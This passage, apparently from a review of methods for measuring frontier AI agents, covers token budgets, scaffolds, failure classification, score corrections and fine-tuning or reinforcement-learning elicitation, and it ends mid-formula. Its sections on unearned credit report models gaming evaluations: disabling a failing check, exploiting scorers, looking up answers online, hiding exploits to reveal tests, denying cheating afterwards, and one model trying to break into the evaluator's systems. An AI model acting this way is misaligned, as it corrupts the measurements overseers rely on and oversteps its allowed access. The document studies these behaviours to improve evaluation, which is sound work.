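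Suppose five runs each have a limit of 8 million tokens. Four succeed, after 0.5, 1, 3 and 7 million tokens, and the fifth reaches the limit. The score is 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 3 million and 80% at 8 million. The score is still rising near the limit, so the evaluator should repeat the test with a higher limit.

A rising curve is a reason to test a larger token budget, but the larger budget may not help. Agents that can see their remaining tokens may rush to submit just before they run out, which makes the curve rise near the limit, wherever it is set. METR saw no clear plateau for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code at 8 million tokens, so it raised the limit to 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed. A flat curve can also mislead, because the agent may just be giving up early. METR thinks that prompts telling Claude Code and Codex not to give up early could moderately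 improve their results.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied token budgets most closely in cybersecurity. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI produced with the security firm Irregular, reported that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other fields. Agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. On software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code.

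A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that, across cyber and software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, or somewhat more slowly. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. A budget of 5 million tokens per task could therefore test agents fairly on short tasks but make long ones impossible to finish.

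Token limits distort time horizons in particular. For the best current models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, since AISI stated in May that the longest task in this suite was 12 hours. By then, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so a precise estimate for such models requires longer tasks as well as larger budgets.

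### What to report with a score

The six parts of a scaffold that Guo and colleagues distinguish make a useful checklist.

| Part | What the evaluator should state |
|---|---|
| Observation | Which results the model sees, and how the scaffold shortens long ones |
| Context | Whether earlier reasoning stays, and what happens when the context is full |
| Control loop | The order of steps, the prompt for each role, and the rule for stopping |
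| Actions | The available tools, internet access, and any step the scaffold carries out by itself |
| Stored work | Which files and notes carry over from one step or attempt to the next |
| Checks | What can reject an action or answer, and whether it has access to the correct answer |

The report should also give the exact versions of the model and harness, the reasoning setting, and the limits on tokens, turns and time. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of score against token budget, especially if the score is still rising. The same number of tokens can cover one long run or several short ones, so the evaluator should say which was used. The report should explain how the harness treats repeated text when it gives token counts, and state how many runs were cut short by bugs or provider errors when it gives success rates.

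Disclosure alone doesn't make two scores comparable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In the first, every model runs with the same specified harness, and the resulting ranking is valid only for that harness. In the second, every model runs with every harness, as in Starace's experiment, which also shows how often the ranking changes. The second design requires more runs, but Starace notes that testing even one alternative scaffold can show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold.

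To estimate the most a model can do, Gundlach and colleagues recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result. As with prompts, the evaluator should choose the scaffold on the tuning tasks and report its score on the evaluation set.

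## Reading failed runs and correcting the score

An agent will fail some runs even with a good scaffold and a large budget, and the success rate doesn't show why. Evaluators find out by reading transcripts, which record the instructions, the model's output, each tool call and each result.

### Three kinds of failure

In March 2024, METR published a procedure for sorting failures and correcting the score. It is meant to estimate what a model could do with moderate further elicitation, without the evaluator having to do all of that work.

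The evaluator first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. The evaluator then runs the agent on development tasks, which are separate from the final test tasks, reads the failures and works on the most common causes. They repeat this until they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with either all the major causes or, if new ones keep appearing, the top five. Then they run the test tasks.

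| Kind of failure | Two examples | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | A bug cuts off part of the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix the fault and rerun, repair it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real limit | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it can't make use of information from earlier in the context | Leave as a failure |
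| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; its browser can't read certain websites | Correct it like a spurious failure, or leave it as a failure after trying to fix it on the development tasks |

A failure is spurious if a small fix would work on nearly every kind of task. It is a trade-off if an easy fix for one task may be useless or harmful on others. For example, an agent told to check its work less will finish more long tasks but make more mistakes on delicate ones. A failure is a real limit if nobody knows of an obvious fix.

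METR gives three tests for recognising spurious failures that come from a model's habits: whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, whether GPT-4 could learn to identify examples of it accurately, and whether the mistake recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model that always stops with most of its tokens unused has a habit that a little training could change. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the resources its plans need, METR counts that as a real limit. METR treats a failure from missing knowledge as spurious if one note in the prompt, such as today's date, would help on all the tasks, but not if the note is a hint that helps with only a single puzzle.

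METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups and respond to fixes as expected. Some of the groups are hard to tell apart. In METR's lists, giving up on a task with plenty of tokens left is spurious, while giving up too easily on a particular approach is a trade-off. Two careful readers could easily put the same run in different groups, so it makes sense to have more than one person sort the failures and to report how often they agree.

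### One set of runs, three scores

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs. Of the 60 failures, 15 are spurious, 20 are due to trade-offs and 25 are due to real limits.

| What the evaluator corrects | Score | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | How well does this agent work as it stands? |
| Spurious failures | 55% | What could the model do once someone removed the simple faults? |
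| Spurious failures and trade-offs | 75% | What could it do if someone adapted the agent to each task? |

A company deciding whether to buy the agent needs the 40% score, as long as the faults are in the product and not in the evaluator's own equipment. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator should report at least 55%, because a person with modest skills who wants to misuse the agent can get around a refusal or fix a bug. The 75% score is relevant to a specialist who cares about one kind of task, such as an attacker willing to build a browser for a single target website. METR's procedure allows either of the higher scores, but the evaluator must decide how to treat trade-offs while still working on the development tasks.

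Both corrected scores generously assume that every corrected run would have succeeded, but a model that refuses a very hard task might have failed it anyway. If the 15 spurious failures had succeeded as often as the other 85 runs, the score would be 47% instead of 55%. Treating the trade-offs this way too gives 62% instead of 75%. Rerunning the repaired tasks would show how many actually succeed. If reruns are too expensive, counting the runs as successes is cautious in a risk assessment, but in an advertisement it would overstate the product's abilities.

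Reading only the failed runs biases the score upward, because each correction can only raise it. METR acknowledged this in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It reviewed failed runs by hand and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked. Removing them raised the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The same change raised GPT-5's horizon by a similar proportion, 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. An evaluator can reduce the bias by applying each correction to every run of the affected task, including the successful ones.

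### Reading thousands of transcripts

One evaluation can produce far more text than a team can read. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) examined 6,390 runs by nine unnamed models on 71 hacking exercises. Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They then used a program to count messages and tool calls, searched for key phrases, and had a language model label individual messages from a smaller sample.

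AISI found a serious fault from the counts alone. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals, which it typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried. Other models stopped working and asked an absent user for help, and two reasoning models hardly reasoned even though their effort setting was high. AISI did not rerun the tests with these faults fixed, so we don't know how much the scores would have risen.

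Searching transcripts for particular phrases misses refusals that are worded differently. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide by staff of AISI, METR and other organisations. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed some clear refusals, so they replaced it with a language model that sorted each transcript into one of four groups, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. Such a program, which they call a scanner, also needs checking. Some scanners began to carry out the task instead of grading it, and others reported content that wasn't there. The guide recommends making the scanner cite the relevant passage and comparing its labels with those of people who haven't seen the scanner's labels. The comparison should include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, so that the evaluator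 can find out what it misses.

The guide also suggests that people read some transcripts themselves, including those from runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, tasks with very different results between attempts, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

### Credit that was not earned

Those quick successes matter because a score can also be too high. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators remove any task whose solution the model has memorised and recalculate the weights of the rest. They first need specific evidence of memorisation, such as long word-for-word quotations from a published solution, or a high score from an agent whose reasoning shows it didn't understand the problem. An unusually good result is not enough by itself, because a developer could then lower a worrying score by declaring the model's best work memorised. For the same reason, METR allows evaluators to alter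 and rerun a task that seems too easy only if it has a clear bug, or if people who repeat it now find it much easier than before.

An agent can also look up the answer during the test. In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old transcripts for this. It found cases on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the player must find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 had solved three puzzles and o3 had solved one by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. In another case, agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

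Lucky guesses are a smaller problem when the answer is long and arbitrary. Every model in CAISI's analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. On tasks with few possible answers, the evaluator can correct for guessing. If P is the score and g the chance of guessing correctly, the share solved in some other way is about

$$\frac{P - g}{1 - g}$$

A score of 40% on tasks with a 10% chance of a correct guess becomes 33%.

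Exploited scorers are harder to deal with because the agent gets full marks by doing something the scorer fails to rule out. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding, but it got the same effect by sending the server an endless stream of random data. When o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check fail, it disabled the check. The score is the same whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. NIST (2025) argues that validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, and that crediting such solutions penalises models that keep to the spirit of the task.

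The rate of exploits varies widely between tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found them in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. In the research tasks, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which may have drawn its attention to exploits and made them easier to find. But those tasks were also harder and used different scaffolds. On one task, o3 eventually exploited the scorer in every run.

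Spot checks can therefore easily miss exploits. If 0.7% of runs contain an exploit, someone who reads 50 transcripts at random has a 70% chance of seeing none. CAISI (2025) has three language models review each transcript and combines their confidence scores. People then check every success that CAISI reports as cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that language-model judges were highly effective at detecting unambiguous exploits in programming, while extra hidden tests of the code added little.

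Asking the model whether it cheated is less effective. AISI monitored its hacking evaluations for cheating, which its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In one exercise that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. AISI now reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and knows of no successful cheating in its reported results.

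### How to count a run that cheated

In the earlier example, the agent succeeded in 40 of 100 runs. If it exploited the scorer in 8 of those successes, the evaluator can count the 8 runs as successes, which leaves the score at 40%, count them as failures, which lowers it to 32%, or discard them, which gives 32 out of 92, or 35%. Counting them as failures also lowers the score corrected for spurious failures from 55% to 47%.

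Counting a run that exploited a loophole as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats the loophole as a legitimate solution. Discarding it assumes that the agent would have solved the discarded tasks as often as the others, which is optimistic if it mostly cheats when it is stuck.

METR ran a monitor over 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It flagged 27, and METR staff confirmed 14 of them as exploits. Counting these 14 as failures made a modest difference, reducing the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The monitor had caught 95% of the exploits in a set of known examples, but those came from other models, and a new model might cheat in ways the set didn't contain.

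The method failed seven months later. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
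|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. A time horizon is so sensitive because of the way evaluators calculate it. They fit a curve to the agent's results on tasks of different lengths:

$$P(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

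Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is 50%. These curves are shallow. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. With that slope, raising the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 45% to 60% would move the 50% horizon from about 13 hours to 26. A suite has few tasks that long, so a handful of disputed runs can change the 50% horizon by a very large amount.

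METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that figure extends to 11,400 hours. The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's usual method and looks the most sensible, but it depends on how much cheating METR detected and on the assumption that the model would have failed all those tasks without cheating. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the test itself may account for some of the cheating.

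METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing systems and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on evidence from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would give better evidence, as it did when Sun and colleagues hid the project history from the same model.

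### Warning signs in the pattern of scores

Evaluators can spot some errors from the scores without reading transcripts. Success rates should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. METR treats failures on easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation, and occasional success on very hard tasks as a possible sign of lucky guessing.

An unusual pattern can also make the overall score misleading. METR's companion protocol from 2024 groups tasks into seven levels, each about four times as long as the one before. It adds up the average success rates to get a total L, and converts this to a horizon in hours with H = 4^L / 60. The protocol includes these two made-up profiles:

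| Time a person needs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Horizon | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

Agent B gets the longer horizon, although it fails 30% of the tasks that take a person 4 to 15 minutes. It might be a strong agent with a fault that ruins some of its short runs, or a weak one that has found loopholes in the long tasks. The evaluator has to read the transcripts to find out which.

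Large differences between runs of the same task are another warning sign. METR's example is an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The instructions may have two reasonable interpretations, the software may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn most of the points. Agents vary a lot between identical runs even without such problems, so this pattern is only a reason to look more closely.

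A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluator has overfitted the agent to the development tasks. Running a less finely tuned version on the test tasks shows whether the tuning has hurt performance on them. If the total score drops significantly after the evaluator excludes and repeats runs with spurious failures, METR treats the drop as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

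### The safety margin and the closing declaration

A corrected score still measures what the model can do with the methods available at the time. In METR's protocol, evaluators add a margin for later improvements, and its size depends on the decision being made. A company about to publish a model's weights has to allow for whatever fine-tuning outsiders may do, and one about to train a larger version has to allow for the extra compute. Evaluators must handle statistical error separately. If the 95% confidence interval includes the danger threshold, they either collect more runs, correcting for stopping as soon as the result looks good, or treat the model as above the threshold.

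The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how METR calculated such a margin. METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do over the next six months. It estimated a range of growth rates from earlier models, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already had an equally capable model internally for 60 days. At a doubling every four months, eight months of growth would turn 2 hours 42 minutes into about 11 hours. METR used the 97.5th percentile of its projections instead of a central estimate, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It set the final limit at 20 hours because other reasonable projections mostly stayed below that. The calculation assumed that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute would break the trend.

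The procedure in METR's guidelines ends with a report in which the evaluators explain every test run with less than the best possible score and address each warning sign. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, so another team would be unlikely to do much better on the test tasks. To say this, they have to rule out that a known method would predictably produce such an improvement, but not that one of a hundred untried ideas would. Finally, they declare that their safety margin is large enough.

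An outside evaluator often can't make the first declaration without help, because the developer may know of better methods. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR obtained written assurances that OpenAI had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically and had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR did not verify these statements independently.

The declarations can be tested later. METR suggests asking a second team to try to beat the score, and comparing the projected performance with models' actual performance. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR measured about two months after the date of its projection, would have been a rough check on the 20-hour limit, but the model's two measurements, 11.3 and 71 hours, fall on opposite sides of that limit.

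## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Prompts, scaffolds and repaired runs do not change a model's weights. To measure what training could add, the evaluator trains a copy of the model on one set of tasks, tests the copy on a separate set, and compares its score with the original's.

### Demonstrations and scorers

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write the tokens in a set of worked examples. For a task x whose worked example has m tokens, w₁ to w_m, training reduces the loss

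$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(w_j \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{j-1})$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss falls as the model's output gets closer to the examples, whether the examples are good or bad. If the examples come from people who solve 60% of the tasks, a model that imitates them perfectly also solves 60%, even if it could have done better with its own approach. Evaluators can discard the failed examples, but they still need a person or another model that can produce successful ones.

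Reinforcement learning needs a scorer instead. In GRPO, a common version, the model makes N attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward r with the average of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Some versions also divide A by the spread of the rewards. Without that division, if one attempt in eight succeeds, its A is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and each failure has an A of −0.125. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts succeeds at least once in only 0.8% of groups of eight.

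The scorer also has to resist exploits, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much a developer's training had added to a model and how much an evaluator could add afterwards. It ran a series of agents on 195 tasks in programming, computer security, question answering and similar fields, with 500,000 tokens per task.

An agent that combined a simple scaffold with the base version of GPT-4, which was trained only to predict text, succeeded on 5 ± 2% of the tasks. The same scaffold succeeded on 30 ± 6% with the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent produced a gain of about the same size.

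METR then added better tools and prompts, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38 ± 6%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

METR concluded that evaluators should test models already trained to follow instructions and act as agents. It suggested more tentatively that dramatically improving such a model isn't easy. The experiment probably exaggerated the effect of OpenAI's training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and included some kinds of task only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one of them. However, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

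Reinforcement learning on automatically scored problems has since become a standard part of building reasoning models, so evaluators now usually start from a model that has already had a lot of it. Further training should therefore add less, which is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 results on hacking, described below. But Starace's and OpenAI's later results showed that evaluators can still gain far more than 8 points by changing the scaffold or the context settings.

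### A worst-case measurement from data to held-out test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the study, which was meant to show how capable a skilled attacker could make the model in these areas. The assumed attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

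The team began by training a version that almost never refused, and checked that this hadn't damaged its general abilities. For the hacking branch, they divided the exercises by purpose:

| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 264 competition puzzles at high-school or college level, or of unrated difficulty | Reinforcement learning |
| Validation | Cybench, without the puzzles that overlapped with other sets | Deciding when to stop training |
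| Final test | Professional-level puzzles and five simulated networks | Reporting the result |

The model worked at its highest reasoning effort with a command line and a web browser. Solutions to many of the puzzles are online, so the team blocked websites that hosted them and pages that contained a puzzle's name or answer. They saw no cheating through the browser.

On the professional puzzles, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI's o3, the comparison model, scored higher than both. None of the models succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a precursor of o3 didn't help, and none of the extra methods the team tried added more than four points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set at least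 once.

Wallace and colleagues examined the model's behavior to explain the small gain. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals didn't help. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already spent a long time training the model to overcome these weaknesses, and 264 puzzles were unlikely to fix them.

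Training made a larger difference in biology, partly because the released model refused many of the questions. The trained version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

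The comparison with o3 is stronger evidence than the comparison with other open models. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals in the biology tests, but the other open models didn't get the same training, so the study underestimates them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on additional text. The study is good evidence about one well-funded effort in 2025, but not about later methods.

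### Uncovered or taught

When a trained copy scores higher than the original model, the training may have added a new ability or uncovered one the original already had. For an upper limit on what people could do with the weights, this difference matters only because it affects the cost of training, since an attacker who can afford the training gets the ability either way. It matters much more for an upper limit on what the original might do by itself, because an ability it already had might appear without any training, but one that the training added would not.

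The type of training doesn't determine whether it elicits a capability or creates one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that supervised fine-tuning on excellent demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced, and that reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour the model already had.

One test is to see how little training suffices. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) limited the number of weights that training could change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, a hundred weights hold 200 bytes, about two sentences of text. That is too little to store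 a body of chemistry knowledge, but it could hold a signal to answer in a certain format or to use knowledge the model already has. It could also hold a short new rule, so the test works best for abilities that obviously require a lot of knowledge.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the amount learned in a different way. During the first pass through n training examples, they record how badly the model predicts each answer before it trains on that answer. They subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

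$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on example i with the weights θ just before training on that example, and L_test is the average loss with the final weights θ*. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

Suppose two models start by giving the right answer to yes-or-no questions a probability of 50%, which is a loss of 1 bit per answer. Training raises that probability to 99% for both, which is a loss of about 0.01 bits. The first model reaches 99% after a single example, so its loss above the final level adds up to about 1 bit over training. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, and its loss above the final level adds up to about 490 bits. The models have identical scores before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already.

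If the answers are random, a model can memorise them, but its predictions for new examples do not improve, so the measure stays near zero. Learning the answer format causes a quick early gain that an evaluator could mistake for a hidden ability. The measure also gives little weight to skills needed only on rare inputs, which is a problem for risk assessment because those inputs may be the dangerous ones.

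*Bits That Count* applied this measure to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Uncovering an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and a single example was often enough to uncover it. The paper also varied the models' prior knowledge and found that this knowledge caused the difference.

That experiment resembles a second kind of test, in which the evaluator gives the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that control model improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the ability. It is hard to find a control that is otherwise equally capable. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on roughly half as much biology-related text as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. After the same training to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability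 would predict. It still had the knowledge, so it could not have served as a control for o4-mini.

Evaluators can also test whether the gain transfers to tasks left out of training. If training on questions about bridges raises a model's score on questions about vaccines, the model must have known more about vaccines than it showed, because the bridge questions can't have taught it about them. If the score doesn't rise, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might be holding back only on vaccines. Redwood Research notes that a model may learn the skill during training if the training and test tasks are very similar, but may keep underperforming on the test tasks if they are very different, because training never corrected it there.

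### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the original model

The debate over whether training uncovers existing abilities or teaches new ones has been most thorough for reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models trained this way with their originals by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models solved more when k was small. When k reached the tens or hundreds, the originals caught up and then solved more. At k = 128 on one set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter original solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version.

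Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. In a hypothetical example with two problems, the original model solves one in 10% of attempts and the other in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the original model solves 96% of the problems on average and the trained model only 50%.

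Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' results at large k. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for 25 school maths problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. A model trained on written reasoning from a stronger model surpassed its original at every k, so training on demonstrations can add abilities that reinforcement learning didn't add in these experiments.

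This is mostly reassuring for an evaluator, because if reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, a higher score after training is evidence about the original model. But the training elicited only part of the original model's capability. With each algorithm Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below what the original could reach in 256 attempts.

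According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), *ProRL* objected early on that these experiments used too narrow a range of problems and stopped too soon for training to find new solutions. Later results are mixed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished models and improved their results at both 1 and 32 attempts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the original model, given 64 attempts at each problem, solved all 29 that training had apparently fixed.

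Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked at 20 published models that could already reason at length before outcome RL. Under tight limits on output length, 82% of the change in their scores came from whether they finished within the limit. Problems that the original model answered wrongly in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, and 3.5% of these apparent advances held up when he resampled the answers or read them.

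The results look different for agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that required searching a set of documents, one by imitating expert solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. For each question type, the table shows how many of 100 new questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

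| Type of question | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the agent something new on the last type, but their evidence is weak. After training, the model solved five questions it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. Nine questions were solved only by the reinforcement-trained copy and one only by the copy trained by imitation, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

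*KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better in two attempts after training than in sixteen attempts before it. The trained agent also solved some questions that the original had failed sixteen times. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original couldn't solve these questions, since a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would fail all sixteen 72% of the time.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead of their originals as k grew on four benchmarks, provided they had enough turns. The trained agents' individual actions were no better on average than the originals'. On a programming test, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of situations, but in 67.3% after a deliberately inserted mistake. The original model assigned fairly high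 probability to the trained agent's individual actions but much lower probability to its complete runs.

This partly reconciles the two sides. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90%, it will succeed 12% of the time. The original model could already do each step, but nobody would have seen it finish the task. Whether the result counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the original is allowed. If capability is defined as what a model can do within a fixed budget, the trained model can do something that the original, for practical purposes, can't.

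### Why training may miss a model's best performance

Redwood Research gives several reasons why even honest, competent training might leave a model below its best.

Human demonstrations may show methods that suit the model badly. Redwood Research gives the example of AI research tasks in which agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. An agent trained to copy the people might lose that advantage. Results from Zhai and colleagues are consistent with this. On the same problems, imitation did worse than reinforcement learning when one search depended on another, and about as well when the two searches were independent. But the demonstrations were built from the benchmark's notes on which passages contained the answer, so the experiment tested unsuitable examples in general rather than human methods. Imitation can also harm other skills. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*,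 supervised fine-tuning on maths lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. An evaluator should therefore train a separate copy of the model for each ability.

Demonstrations are also expensive, and a handful may not be enough. The experiments on uncovering suggest that this is a minor problem when the model already has the ability, and *The Elicitation Game* found fine-tuning the most effective method on models trained to hide an ability behind a password. A shortage of demonstrations matters more when the model has to be taught the skill, because the result depends on how much data the evaluator could afford. Plotting the held-out score against the number of training examples helps show which case applies. If the score is still rising when the data runs out, the final score is probably too low.

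In reinforcement learning, the model must find a good strategy before training can strengthen it. Redwood Research worries that there may be too many strategies to search. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models in a puzzle world. A key normally opened a chest, but after two failures it was better to switch to another tool. The researchers controlled how often the original model made that switch.

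Training runs mostly learned to switch tools for every type of puzzle or for none. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups with at least one success:

$$S = \sum_{g=1}^{G}\left[1-(1-p_g)^N\right]$$

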